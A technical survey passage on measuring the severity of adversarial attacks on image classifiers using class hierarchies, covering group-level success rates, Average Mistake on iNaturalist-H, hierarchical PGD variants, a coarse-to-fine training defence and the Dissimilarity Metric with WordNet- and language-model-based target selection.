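Hu and colleagues chose their broader categories partly by hand. They removed those they considered too general, such as "insect", but kept "bird" and "beetle". An attack that turns a goldfinch into an ostrich therefore counts as a failure, while one that turns a beetle into a bee counts as a success.

A weakness of any fixed grouping is that it ignores errors within a group and counts all errors between groups equally. To show how much the choice of grouping matters, we can score ten invented label changes between CIFAR-100 classes, five from each of two attacks, under two groupings. The first is CIFAR-100's own. The second, which the maker of a driverless car might prefer, has groups for people, two-wheelers, larger vehicles, animals and everything else.

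| Attack | Label change | CIFAR-100's groups | Driverless-car groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | bus to streetcar | counts | free |
| A | pickup truck to tractor | counts | free |
| A | wolf to fox | counts | free |
| A | dolphin to shark | counts | free |
| A | spider to beetle | counts | free |
| B | bicycle to bus | free | counts |
| B | motorcycle to train | free | counts |
| B | boy to man | free | free |
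| B | maple to oak | free | free |
| B | man to motorcycle | counts | counts |
| **A** | **group-level success** | **5 of 5** | **0 of 5** |
| **B** | **group-level success** | **1 of 5** | **3 of 5** |

Both attacks have a fooling rate of 100%, but attack A looks far stronger under the first grouping and harmless under the second. CIFAR-100 splits its vehicles into two groups, putting buses with bicycles but not with streetcars. It also counts "wolf to fox" the same as "man to motorcycle", because both errors cross into another group.

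The group boundaries in the ImageNet studies raise similar doubts. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the roughly 50% group-level success rates of earlier attacks to confusion between devices and containers. Merging those two groups would mean these errors no longer counted as successes, even though the images would be the same. Dong and colleagues give "freight car" and "taxi" as examples of classes under the parent "car", though WordNet lists them under different senses of "car".

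A grouping is easiest to defend when the task defines it. Shamsabadi and colleagues mention a collection of 365 kinds of scene, 60 of them private. Someone who wants to hide that a photograph shows a private place gains nothing if the label changes to another private place. ImageNet has no such task, so a single grouping is hard to justify. Reporting the rate under several groupings would at least show whether the attacks rank in the same order. A graded score removes the need for groups. For example, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) takes account of the distance between two classes in WordNet.

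## Measuring severity as distance in a class tree

A group-level success rate records only whether an attack moves the label into a different group. A class tree groups classes at several levels, so it can grade a wrong label by how far up the tree the old and new labels meet. The usual measure is the height of their lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that contains both. A node's height is the number of links between it and the furthest class below it, so the distance is 0 for identical labels and the full height of the tree for labels that share only the root.

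*Making Better Mistakes* traces this measure to the papers that introduced ImageNet and to Deng and colleagues, who in 2010 trained classifiers to minimise it. Interest faded after the ImageNet contest dropped its hierarchical error. In 2019, *Making Better Mistakes* returned to the measure and found that, among well-known networks, newer ones made far fewer errors on ImageNet than older ones, but their errors were hardly less severe.

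### A biological tree

*A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) used the distance to score attacks. Its benchmark, iNaturalist-H, contains photographs of 1,010 species arranged in a tree based on biological classification. The tree has 3 kingdoms, 4 phyla, 9 classes (in the biological sense, such as birds), 34 orders, 57 families and 72 genera. The table uses a mallard as an example. Its last column gives the average number of other species at each distance, calculated from the published branch sizes.

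| Distance | Lowest shared rank | Mallard and... | Other species at this distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | genus | northern pintail | 15 |
| 2 | family | wood duck | 7 |
| 3 | order | southern screamer | 17 |
| 4 | class | house sparrow | 328 |
| 5 | phylum | turtle | 143 |
| 6 | kingdom | butterfly | 49 |
| 7 | none | oak | 450 |

A random wrong label would be about 5.5 away on average. Every species is at the same depth, so Wu-Palmer similarity avoids the problem caused by WordNet's uneven depth. With the root at depth 1, Wu-Palmer similarity in this tree is 1 − d/8, where d is the distance.

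### Average Mistake under PGD

Jeanneret and colleagues report robust accuracy together with Average Mistake, a measure they take from *Making Better Mistakes*. If $E$ is the set of misclassified images and $d$ the tree distance, then

$$\text{Average Mistake} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} d(y_i, \mathrm{post}_i)$$

A ResNet-18 given ordinary adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 4 had an accuracy of 29.64% on unaltered images and 11.07% under 50-step PGD, but its Average Mistake was 3.25 in both cases. When the number of PGD steps rose from 5 to 100, accuracy fell from 13.85% to 11.06%, while Average Mistake stayed at 3.25 throughout.

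They attacked only the images that the network had classified correctly, so its earlier errors did not change. Adding the new errors left the average severity the same, so the new errors must have been about as severe as the old ones. This matches the CIFAR-10 comparison by Ma and colleagues, in which PGD only slightly lowered the share of an ordinary network's errors that stayed in the right group.

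Adversarial training may have affected severity more than PGD did. In *Making Better Mistakes*, a ResNet-18 without this training classified 56% of unaltered iNaturalist-H test images correctly, with an Average Mistake of 2.43. The two studies used similar but not identical set-ups, so the gap between 2.43 and 3.25 is only a rough estimate of how much adversarial training increased the Average Mistake.

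### What to divide by

Average Mistake divides by the number of errors, which an attack can change. Suppose a network mislabels 60 of 100 photographs before any attack, at an average distance of 3. Attack A flips 10 of the 40 correctly labeled photographs to labels at distance 6. Attack B makes the same 10 flips and also flips 20 more of the 40 to labels at distance 1.

| | Before the attack | Attack A | Attack B |
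|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Total distance | 180 | 240 | 260 |
| **Average Mistake** | **3.00** | **3.43** | **2.89** |
| **Average over flipped images** | | **6.00** | **2.67** |
| **Average over all images** | **1.80** | **2.40** | **2.60** |

Attack B does all the damage of attack A and more, yet its Average Mistake is lower than the network's score before the attack. Additional errors lower the average whenever they are milder on average than the existing ones. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) identified this flaw in the metric for ordinary classification in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*.

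They found that training methods meant to produce milder errors had mostly just added mild errors to the severe ones. In *Making Better Mistakes*, for example, one method lowered Average Mistake on iNaturalist-H from 2.43 to 2.11 compared with ordinary training, but raised the error rate from 44% to 60%. Averaged over all images, with correct labels counted as 0, the distance rose from 1.07 to 1.27.

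Attack A illustrates dilution. Its flips are at distance 6, but Average Mistake rises only from 3.00 to 3.43 because 60 of the 70 errors were there before. In general, if a share $E_0$ of the images was wrong before the attack, at an average distance $A_0$, and the attack flips a further share $F$ at an average distance $A_F$, then

$$\text{Average Mistake} = \frac{E_0 A_0 + F A_F}{E_0 + F}, \qquad \text{average over all images} = E_0 A_0 + F A_F$$

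For the network with 29.64% accuracy, $E_0$ is 0.70 and $F$ under PGD is 0.19. The attack therefore caused about a fifth of the errors that Average Mistake counts. Moving every flip one level further away in the tree would have raised the score by only 0.21.

Jeanneret and colleagues noticed this problem when Average Mistake levelled off in their results, and also calculated $A_F$ by itself, which they called the flipped Average Mistake. This removes the dilution, but an attack that flips only one photograph in ten thousand gets the maximum score of 7 if the new class is in another kingdom.

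Karthik and colleagues prefer the average distance over all images, which always rises when an attack adds errors. However, this average depends heavily on the number of errors. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) objects that it favours models with fewer mistakes and so fails to isolate severity, and *Making Better Mistakes* found that it rose almost linearly with the ordinary error rate.

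For attacks, reporting both $F$ and $A_F$ is probably most informative. Their product is the amount the attack adds to the average over all images, provided the attack does not change the earlier errors.

### Attacks that use the tree

PGD has no information about the tree, so its average distance doesn't show how severe an attack could be. Jeanneret and colleagues kept PGD's method of taking small steps and replaced the loss that it tries to raise. Let $z_j$ be the logit of species $j$ and $y$ the true species. The near-class attack (their Lower Hierarchical Attack) compares the true species only with those at distance $h$ or less:

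$$L_{\text{near}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j:\, d(y,j) \le h} e^{z_j}}$$

The far-class attack (Greater Hierarchical Attack) compares it only with those at distance $h$ or more:

$$L_{\text{far}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y} + \sum_{j:\, d(y,j) \ge h} e^{z_j}}$$

The parent-node attack (Node-based Hierarchical Attack) works on whole branches. It gives each node $k$ at height $h$ the highest logit of any species below it, $m_k = \max_{i \text{ under } k} z_i$, and tries to make the true species' branch, $k(y)$, lose to another:

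$$L_{\text{parent}} = -\log \frac{e^{m_{k(y)}}}{\sum_{k \text{ at height } h} e^{m_k}}$$

The exact probability of a branch is the sum of its species' probabilities. Using the highest logit among those species is a quicker approximation. For two species with logits of 10 and 9, the exact logit for the branch is 10.31, while the approximation gives 10.

To see how the losses differ, suppose the network gives a photograph of a mallard logits of 10 for mallard, 9 for northern pintail, 6 for house sparrow and 5 for oak. The second column shows what happens if the mallard and the pintail, which belong to the same genus, swap logits.

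| Loss | Before | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Near-class, same genus | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Far-class, outside the genus | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Parent-node, genus | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Changing the prediction from mallard to pintail counts as a success for PGD and the near-class attack. It doesn't help the parent-node attack, which succeeds only when a species outside the genus scores higher than both ducks. The far-class loss rises slightly because the mallard's logit has fallen, so that attack can also end at the pintail, even though its loss doesn't include the pintail.

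The next table gives results for a network trained with a limit of 4 and tuned to do well against PGD. The accuracy and Average Mistake figures are from Jeanneret and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from those figures with the formulas above, and rounding makes the flipped averages uncertain by up to about 0.1.

| Attack | Accuracy | Average Mistake | Average over flipped images | Average over all images |
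|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 3.21 | | 2.20 |
| PGD | 12.3% | 3.20 | 3.2 | 2.81 |
| Near-class, same genus | 14.6% | 2.98 | 2.0 | 2.54 |
| Near-class, same order | 13.8% | 3.02 | 2.3 | 2.60 |
| Far-class, outside the order | 15.6% | 3.34 | 3.9 | 2.82 |
| Far-class, outside the phylum | 18.4% | 3.33 | 4.0 | 2.72 |
| Parent-node, genus | 15.1% | 3.38 | 4.1 | 2.87 |
| Parent-node, order | 16.4% | 3.41 | 4.3 | 2.85 |
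| Parent-node, kingdom | 23.1% | 3.36 | 4.6 | 2.58 |

PGD causes the most errors, and the parent-node attack ranks first in the other three columns, but at a different level in each. At the kingdom level, its flips are the most severe, but its average severity over all images is among the lowest because it flips so few of them.

On the network with 29.64% accuracy, Jeanneret and colleagues found that the parent-node attack's successful flips were 0.86 to 1.67 further away than PGD's, depending on the level. In the table above, Average Mistake shows a gain of at most 0.21, so dilution hides most of the difference.

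None of the attacks fully controls the new label. A flip to another kingdom has a distance of 7, but the kingdom-level attack's flips average only 4.6. At most about 60% of them could have changed the kingdom, even if all the others stayed within the genus, at distance 1.

The near-class attack slightly outdid PGD when it left out only the most distant species. At most, it lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points more than PGD did, or about 40 of the 42,140 validation images. Jeanneret and colleagues suspect that some of the gradients PGD follows are useless and hinder the attack.

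Which images the researchers attack also affects the score. Jeanneret and colleagues combined the parent-node loss at the order level with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. This time they also attacked photographs that the network had assigned to the wrong species but the right order. At a limit of 4, accuracy was 16.7%, about the same as for the order-level attack in the table, but Average Mistake was 4.32, compared with 3.41. Most of that increase probably comes from making existing errors worse, which the ordinary procedure doesn't allow.

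### Training from coarse to fine

Jeanneret and colleagues also proposed a defence, Curriculum for Hierarchical Adversarial Training (CHAT). The network undergoes adversarial training in seven stages, first learning to tell the three kingdoms apart, then the phyla, and so on down to species. At each new stage the last layer grows, and every new node starts with a copy of its parent's weights. The first three stages take up only 6% of training and the species stage takes up 65%, because the lower levels of the tree have many more categories.

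They report that, averaged over attacks, the curriculum raised robust accuracy by 1.85 points and lowered Average Mistake by 0.17. The accuracy gains they list for the test set are 1.45 points for near-class attacks, 1.72 for far-class attacks and 1.91 for parent-node attacks. These average 1.69 points, slightly less than the reported 1.85.

A further experiment shows which parts of the method matter:

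| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Average Mistake, no attack | Accuracy, PGD | Average Mistake, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 29.64% | 3.25 | 11.07% | 3.25 |
| Curriculum with evenly spaced stages | 26.39% | 2.97 | 10.52% | 3.04 |
| Curriculum without copied weights | 34.02% | 3.04 | 11.90% | 3.05 |
| Full curriculum | 34.11% | 2.98 | 12.15% | 3.01 |

Most of the benefit comes from learning the levels in order and spending enough time on the last one. Copying the weights adds little. The version with evenly spaced stages makes more errors than standard training but has a lower Average Mistake. On unaltered images, its Average Mistake is also marginally lower than the full curriculum's, although the full curriculum's accuracy is nearly 8 percentage points higher.

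It is less clear that the curriculum makes a network better at resisting attacks. In this experiment, it raised accuracy by 4.5 points without an attack but by only 1.1 points under PGD. PGD fooled the standard network on 62.7% of the images that network had classified correctly without an attack, and the curriculum network on 64.4% of its own. The gain in accuracy under PGD therefore came from the curriculum network classifying more images correctly before the attack.

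The curriculum's results were somewhat better when the networks were tuned separately for each method. PGD's success rate on correctly classified images fell from 60.7% to 59.3% at a limit of 4, and from 78.1% to 73.9% at a limit of 8. However, the curriculum networks also trained for more repetitions on each batch of images (eight instead of six). With TRADES at a limit of 8, the curriculum raised accuracy on unaltered images by 9.9 points and robust accuracy by less than half a point.

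The fall in severity has a similar explanation. On the tuned networks, the curriculum lowered Average Mistake by 0.16 to 0.27 before any attack. The average distance of PGD's flips, calculated from the published figures, hardly moved:

| Perturbation limit | Flipped average, standard | Flipped average, curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 6 | 3.44 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 3.45 | 3.49 |

Rounding alone could account for differences of this size. The curriculum seems to have made the network's ordinary errors milder, and those errors then lowered the average under attack.

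### Trees of different shapes

Heights aren't comparable between trees. *Making Better Mistakes* also used tieredImageNet-H, which has 608 ImageNet classes in a WordNet-based tree of height 13. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training had an Average Mistake of 6.97 on tieredImageNet-H and 2.43 on iNaturalist-H, but this doesn't mean its errors were nearly three times as bad on the former. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* points out that in a skewed tree most classes may have no neighbour at distance 1, which raises every model's score.

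Levels within one tree are also uneven. *Making Better Mistakes* recommends reading height as a logarithmic scale, because the number of classes under a node tends to multiply with each level. This growth is irregular in iNaturalist-H, where, for an average species, going from distance 1 to 2 adds only 7 species and going from 3 to 4 adds 328.

*LCA-on-the-Line* (2024), which uses tree distance to study how classifiers cope with unfamiliar kinds of images, offers two alternatives to height. One adds up the links from both labels to their shared ancestor. The other measures how much information is lost by naming the ancestor instead of the true class, which is $\log_2 n$ bits if all classes are equally common and the ancestor has $n$ classes below it. Moving up from an order of 40 species to a taxonomic class of 368 then adds 3.2 bits, while moving up from a phylum of 511 to a kingdom of 560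 adds only 0.1, although height counts each move as 1.

The choice of distance may matter little in practice. *Making Better Mistakes* compared height with the Jiang-Conrath distance, which also uses information content, and found no meaningful difference, but it tested only errors made without an attack. The parent-node attack pushes labels across one chosen level of the tree, so its score could depend more on the weight given to that level.

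Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*, argue that both Average Mistake and the average over all images are hard to interpret across trees and inadequate unless accuracy is reported too. They also examine the average distance of a network's top k predictions, which ignores the order of those predictions. On CIFAR-100, the best possible ordering of 20 predictions and its reverse both scored 2.06. Their replacement, the Hierarchically Ordered Preference Score, compares the order of the predictions with the order that the tree implies, and combines accuracy and severity in one number. They designed it for ordinary classification, and under attack a single number would make it harder to tell many mild flips from a few severe ones.

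Recent work on attacks uses class trees mainly for purposes other than measuring severity. Heidarizadeh and colleagues count successes at two levels without measuring distance. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* shows how to build WordNet distance into the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. The method uses training images to estimate which directions would move an image into another class, then measures how far a perturbation goes in those directions, so heavy blur can count as a small change.

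Dong and colleagues' method is the closest to the curriculum, but it trains on all levels at once. Each perturbation is chosen to raise a weighted sum of the losses at six levels, with the most weight on individual classes. They also trained with five trees together, since the same classes can belong to many different trees. Average accuracy under PGD over 15 datasets rose from 44.3% with one tree to 45.4% with five. They report accuracy rather than tree distance, so it's unclear whether the remaining errors became milder.

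## Choosing target classes and scoring damage by class similarity

The hierarchical attacks on iNaturalist-H steered labels towards distant branches of a tree, but didn't fully control where they ended up. A targeted attack aims at a single class, which the tester has to choose. In *NetSat*, Filus and Domańska (2023) introduced a new attack and the Dissimilarity Metric (DM), a score for the damage an attack causes. In *Similarity-driven adversarial testing of neural networks*, Filus and Domańska (2024) then chose the classes most and least similar to the true class as targets, using WordNet or network weights to measure similarity. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) took the similarities from language models instead.

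### The Dissimilarity Metric

DM compares class weight vectors, as QI-Vis does, but it uses a ranking where QI-Vis has a threshold. Filus and Żarski give the clearest recipe:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the weight vectors of every pair of classes in the attacked network.
2. For each class, list all the classes from most to least similar. The class itself comes first, at place 0.
3. For each attacked image, find the place of the post-attack label in the true class's list.
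4. Divide each place by the highest possible place, and average over all the images.

If $s_y(c)$ is the place of class $c$ in the list for class $y$, and there are $C$ classes and $N$ images, then

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_{y_i}(\mathrm{post}_i)}{C-1}$$

Here are two invented lists for a network with six classes, with the cosine similarities in brackets:

| Place | True class: Norfolk terrier | True class: truck |
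|---|---|---|
| 0 | Norfolk terrier (1.00) | truck (1.00) |
| 1 | Norwich terrier (0.40) | bus (0.35) |
| 2 | beagle (0.22) | mixing bowl (0.01) |
| 3 | mixing bowl (0.03) | beagle (−0.03) |
| 4 | bus (−0.02) | Norfolk terrier (−0.05) |
| 5 | truck (−0.05) | Norwich terrier (−0.06) |

Suppose an attacker alters three photographs of Norfolk terriers and two of trucks. The classifier still labels one terrier correctly (0), but it labels another a Norwich terrier (1/5) and the third a truck (5/5). It labels one truck a bus (1/5) and the other a mixing bowl (2/5). The fooling rate is 80%, and DM is (0 + 0.2 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.4)/5 = 0.36.

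ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the highest place is 999. The lowest score for a wrong label is 1/999, or about 0.001, for the class in place 1. If an attack moved every image to its nearest wrong class, the fooling rate would be 100% and DM would be 0.001. DM would also be 0.001 if the attack moved one image in a thousand to the most distant class and left the rest correctly labelled. A random wrong label scores 0.5 on average.

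The example also shows that converting similarities to ranks loses information. Terrier to beagle and truck to mixing bowl both score 0.4, although the first pair has a similarity of 0.22 and the second only 0.01. Terrier to truck scores 1 and truck to terrier scores 0.8, although the similarity is the same in both directions. On a real network, most of the scale covers classes that hardly differ in similarity. Mopuri and colleagues found that GoogLeNet's similarities go down to about −0.25 and that about 95% are below 0.1. In an average list, roughly the last 950 ranks therefore cover a range of only 0.35.

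The notes to the code for the first paper, *NetSat* (2023) by researchers at IITiS, describe DM as a measure of "semantic damage". That name is misleading because the metric takes its similarities from the network's weights, not from the meanings of the labels.

### Random and least-likely targets

Most targeted tests pick the target class at random or use the class that the network ranks last. Random targets make results noisy because some classes are much harder to reach than others. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) gives the example of a cat, which is easier to turn into a dog than into an airplane. The paper compared seven attacks with random targets, and the success rates fluctuated so much that it was hard to see how they depended on the network layer.

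Some targets are hard to reach whatever the original picture shows. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports how often one attack made a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 output each of five target classes:

| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| bicycle | 95.3% |
| tiger | 87.0% |
| motorcycle | 82.4% |
| cup | 65.3% |
| road | 14.6% |

Road was also the hardest of the five on four other networks. The suggested reason is that networks recognise some classes by features, such as colours, that are hard to reproduce in an attack.

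If every image gets its own random target, much of this noise averages out. With about 900 images, the standard error of a success rate is at most 1.7 percentage points. But the average mixes easy and hard targets, so it doesn't show how well the attack does on either. Carlini and Wagner found the easiest and hardest targets by attacking every wrong class. On ImageNet, where that would take 999 attacks per image, they tried 100 random targets instead, which gives only a 10% chance of including the easiest class.

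Targeting the least-likely class requires just one attack per image, but the target depends on both the network and the image. Two networks may rank different classes last for the same photograph, so the attack would have a different target on each. Filus and Cruz-Duarte also object that the choice is hard to explain, because it may depend on the background, other objects in the picture or wrong labels in the training data. The lowest-ranked classes also tend to have nearly equal logits, as with the poodle photograph, so a tiny change in the picture could put a different class last.

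### Looking up the target in a table

Similarity-based selection gives each class two fixed targets. If $\mathrm{sim}(y, c)$ is the similarity between the true class $y$ and another class $c$, the targets are

$$c^{+} = \underset{c \neq y}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(y, c), \qquad c^{-} = \underset{c \neq y}{\arg\min}\ \mathrm{sim}(y, c)$$

The most similar class, $c^{+}$, is meant to be the easiest target and the least similar class, $c^{-}$, the hardest. Researchers compute both targets for every class once and store them in a table, so every photograph of a Norfolk terrier has the same two targets, whatever else is in the picture. If the similarities come from outside the attacked network, the targets are also the same for every network.

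*Similarity-driven adversarial testing of deep networks* (2023), IITiS's code for the 2024 paper, builds such tables from a network's weights, Wu-Palmer similarity, and path similarity, which falls as the shortest path between two classes in WordNet gets longer. Filus and Cruz-Duarte wanted to avoid the weights because they differ between networks, and WordNet because it produces ties and its labels have to be matched by hand.

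Their alternative is to give each class name, such as "school bus", to a pretrained model and compare the resulting embeddings by cosine similarity. They tried BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words; TinyLLAMA, a small language model trained to predict the next word; and CLIP, the image-text model, which received only the class names. With this method, no one has to match labels by hand, and exact ties are unlikely.

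However, names can be ambiguous. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one a bird and the other a machine. If a model receives only the name, it produces the same embedding for both, and each becomes the other's most similar class. WordNet gives them separate entries.

### Five attacks on three networks

Filus and Cruz-Duarte attacked MobileNetV2, EfficientNetV2-B0 and ResNet50V2, all trained on ImageNet, using images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 884 images. The five attacks were FGSM, PGD, CW, the momentum iterative method (MIM) and SPSA. MIM takes repeated steps like PGD, but each step also carries over part of the direction of earlier ones. SPSA estimates which way to change the image by testing small random changes, so it doesn't need the network's gradients.

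The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of attack and network:

| Similarity source | TSR, most similar | TSR, least similar | Fooling rate, most similar | Fooling rate, least similar | DM, most similar | DM, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet (Wu-Palmer) | 55.6% | 43.8% | 83% | 80% | 0.120 | 0.292 |
| CLIP | 55.3% | 39.2% | 83% | 77% | 0.125 | 0.312 |
| BERT | 47.7% | 40.7% | 81% | 78% | 0.188 | 0.297 |
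| TinyLLAMA | 45.9% | 39.9% | 80% | 78% | 0.216 | 0.303 |

PGD's targeted success rate (TSR) is at least 99% throughout, which confirms that the figures count hits despite the misprint in the published formula.

All four sources produced similar targets that were easier to hit than the dissimilar ones. Filus and Cruz-Duarte conclude that WordNet and CLIP are best for finding easy targets, and that the three pretrained models are better than WordNet at finding hard ones. They base the second conclusion on the lower TSR and higher DM in the "least similar" columns. (Their own table of DM values highlights the wrong entries. It marks TinyLLAMA as best for similar targets and WordNet as best for dissimilar ones, the reverse of what the text concludes.)

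The averages combine attacks that almost always hit the target with attacks that rarely do. Here are the same targeted success rates, recalculated separately for the two kinds of attack:

| Similarity source | CW, FGSM and SPSA, most similar | CW, FGSM and SPSA, least similar | MIM and PGD, most similar | MIM and PGD, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 27% | 7% | 99% | 99% |
| CLIP | 26% | 1% | 99% | 96% |
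| BERT | 14% | 3% | 98% | 98% |
| TinyLLAMA | 11% | 2% | 98% | 96% |

PGD reaches almost any target class, so testing with it doesn't show which targets are hard. The weaker attacks reach the dissimilar targets chosen with WordNet about five times as often as those chosen with CLIP.

The weaker attacks also fail in different ways. When CW misses its target, the label nearly always stays the same, so its fooling rate and TSR are almost equal. FGSM has a fooling rate of 87% to 95%, but its TSR for dissimilar targets is at most 4%. DM is useful here because it measures how far FGSM moved the labels even when it missed the target.

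For some of the similar targets, the TSR is one point higher than the fooling rate. This can happen only if the network gave some images the target label before the attack. The target depends on the true class, so a Norfolk terrier that the network already mistook for a Norwich terrier would count as a success even if the attack didn't change its label.

### How much do the similarity sources differ?

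The differences between the sources look small beside the published standard deviations. For dissimilar targets, CLIP and WordNet differ by 4.6 percentage points in TSR, with standard deviations of nearly 50 points, and by 0.02 in DM, with standard deviations of about 0.2. For similar targets, the standard deviations of TSR are around 40 points.

But these standard deviations describe the spread among the 15 combinations of attack and network, not the uncertainty of the averages. They are large because PGD succeeds on nearly every target and FGSM on hardly any. Since every source faced the same 15 combinations, comparing the sources within each combination is a fairer test.

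For dissimilar targets, CLIP's TSR is lower than WordNet's in 11 of the 15 combinations of attack and model, and equal in the other four. The largest gaps are 15 points, for CW on MobileNetV2 and MIM on ResNet50V2. These are too large to be chance, since the standard error of a rate near 25% is about 1.5 points with 884 images. BERT's TSR is also never higher than WordNet's. For similar targets, CLIP and WordNet are practically equal. CLIP's TSR is higher in three combinations, lower in six and equal in six, and the difference is never more than two points.

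CLIP's dissimilar targets were therefore harder to hit than WordNet's in this experiment, but it is less clear that this is because CLIP judges dissimilarity better. All 15 combinations use the same table of targets for each source, and some classes are hard to reach from any starting class, as the CIFAR-100 results for "road" show. If one class with an unusual name is the least similar to hundreds of others, the test mostly measures how hard that class is to reach. Filus and Cruz-Duarte don't report how many different targets each source produced.

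WordNet's result also depends partly on how the sorting program happened to order tied classes. Repeating the test several times, breaking ties at random, would show how much this matters.

The DM gap is harder to judge because a difference of 0.02 is about 20 places in a list of 999, and the 15 separate values appear only in a plot. Among similar targets, the gap between WordNet and TinyLLAMA is nearly 100 places. This fits the TSR results, in which TinyLLAMA's similar targets were the hardest to hit.

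DM also includes damage that the attack didn't cause. With CLIP's dissimilar targets, one combination changed the labels of only 0.57% of the images. Even if all of those images had moved to the most distant class, they would have added only 0.0057 to DM, yet no combination had a DM below 0.0124. More than half of that combination's DM must therefore come from images that the network misclassified before the attack. Subtracting the network's DM on unaltered images would remove that contribution.

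A low DM is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the new labels are close to the true ones or that the attack failed on most images. Filus and Cruz-Duarte have the first meaning in mind when they write that, for similar targets, DM should be as low as possible without being zero. Dividing DM by the share of misclassified images, as Filus and Żarski do for ordinary errors, gives the average severity of the errors alone.

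### Targets near the middle of the list

For dissimilar targets, a perfect match between a similarity source and the attacked network would give a DM of 1, because the target would always be last in the network's own list. PGD hit its target on at least 99% of images, so its DM is almost exactly the targets' average position in that list. The highest published DM in any combination was far below 1, at 0.566 for CLIP, 0.533 for TinyLLAMA, 0.530 for BERT and 0.490 for WordNet, compared with an average of 0.5 for a randomly chosen wrong class.

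Measured by these networks' weights, the least similar classes according to WordNet and the language models are on average about as distant as random ones, and WordNet's may even be slightly closer. Random targets would have been a useful baseline, but Filus and Cruz-Duarte compared the language models only with WordNet. Their results show that dissimilar targets are harder to hit than similar ones, but not that they are harder than random targets or the hardest available. Carlini and Wagner's procedure of attacking every wrong class could settle this on a small sample of images.

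The result is less surprising given an earlier finding that weight similarity correlates only weakly with WordNet path similarity. Filus and Domańska (2025), in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, compared the two measures over all pairs of ImageNet classes in 42 networks and found rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.375. For the three networks in the attack study, the correlation was 0.11 for MobileNetV2, 0.19 for EfficientNetV2-B0 and 0.20 for ResNet50V2.

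The same study also reports much higher cosine similarities, 0.82 to 0.86, between the network and WordNet tables, but the rank correlation is more relevant because DM depends on order. Two lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity even when their orders differ. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) have opposite orders but a cosine similarity of 0.8.

When a network's class similarities differ from WordNet's, the network is not always wrong. The five classes closest to "ski" by WordNet path similarity are lighter, pick, remote control, oil filter and pier. The five closest by ResNet101's weights are snowmobile, alp, ski mask, bobsled and snowplow. WordNet groups skis with other manufactured objects, while the network associates them with snow. For "tiger shark", both lists begin with other sharks.

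### Computing DM without images

Testers can also calculate DM before running an attack, by assuming that every attack hits its target. This static DM is the target's average position in the true class's list, taken over all 1,000 classes. Filus and Cruz-Duarte found that it followed the same pattern as the DM measured after the attacks. Both were highest for TinyLLAMA and lowest for CLIP and WordNet when the targets were similar, and highest for CLIP when they were dissimilar. They conclude that testers can assess a network's vulnerability to some extent in advance.

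Much of this agreement follows from the definitions. If an attack hits the target, the post-attack label is the target, and the image adds exactly what the static calculation assumed. With a TSR of $h$,

$$\mathrm{DM} = h \cdot D_{\mathrm{hit}} + (1-h)\cdot D_{\mathrm{miss}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{hit}}$ is the average normalised place of the targets on the images where the attack succeeded, and $D_{\mathrm{miss}}$ is the average normalised place of the post-attack labels on the rest. For PGD, $h$ is at least 0.99, so the measured DM can differ from the average place of the targets by at most 0.01. The static version averages over classes and the measured one over images, but this makes little difference if the images are spread evenly over the classes. MIM's agreement is almost as automatic, since its TSR never falls below 80%.

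The success rates of the weaker attacks are better evidence, because DM is not defined in a way that makes distant targets harder to hit. Among the sets of similar targets, TinyLLAMA's had the highest static DM, and the weaker attacks hit it least often. The same was true of CLIP's set among the dissimilar targets. This supports static DM as a rough guide to how difficult a set of targets will be, though the evidence covers only four similarity sources. A stronger test would check, image by image, whether the target's place in the list predicts whether a weak attack reaches it.

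### Do ordinary errors follow the weights?

DM assumes that networks easily confuse classes with similar weight vectors. Filus and colleagues examined this in their 2025 study of semantic depth, using the errors that eight networks made on unattacked images from 100 ImageNet classes. For each network, they built two graphs, one linking classes with similar weight vectors and the other linking classes that the network often confuses. In both, they kept only the strongest links needed to connect the classes without forming a loop, which leaves at most 99 of the 4,950 possible links.

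They then counted how many links of one graph also appeared in the other. If a network's weights link wolf with fox, fox with lion, and lion with tiger, and its errors link only the first two of these pairs, then two thirds of the weight links match confusions. They also counted how many of the confusions matched weight links.

To compare the weights with WordNet, they measured the depth of the lowest shared ancestor of each linked pair and averaged it over the graph. Without dividing the classes into clusters first, the results were:

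| Source of the links | Average depth of the shared ancestor |
|---|---|
| WordNet similarity measures | 8.52 to 8.56 |
| ViT-B | 7.64 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 7.62 |
| Swin | 7.58 |
| MobileNetV2 | 7.34 |
| ConvNeXt | 7.33 |
| ResNet-152 | 7.29 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.13 |
| MaxViT | 7.08 |

The networks come fairly close to WordNet, which suggests that most of their strongest links join related classes. Filus and colleagues describe ancestors at depths of 7 to 9 as specific categories, but this is true of only some branches because WordNet's depth is uneven. At depth 7, the path to coral reef has reached "reef", while the path to golden retriever has only reached "animal".

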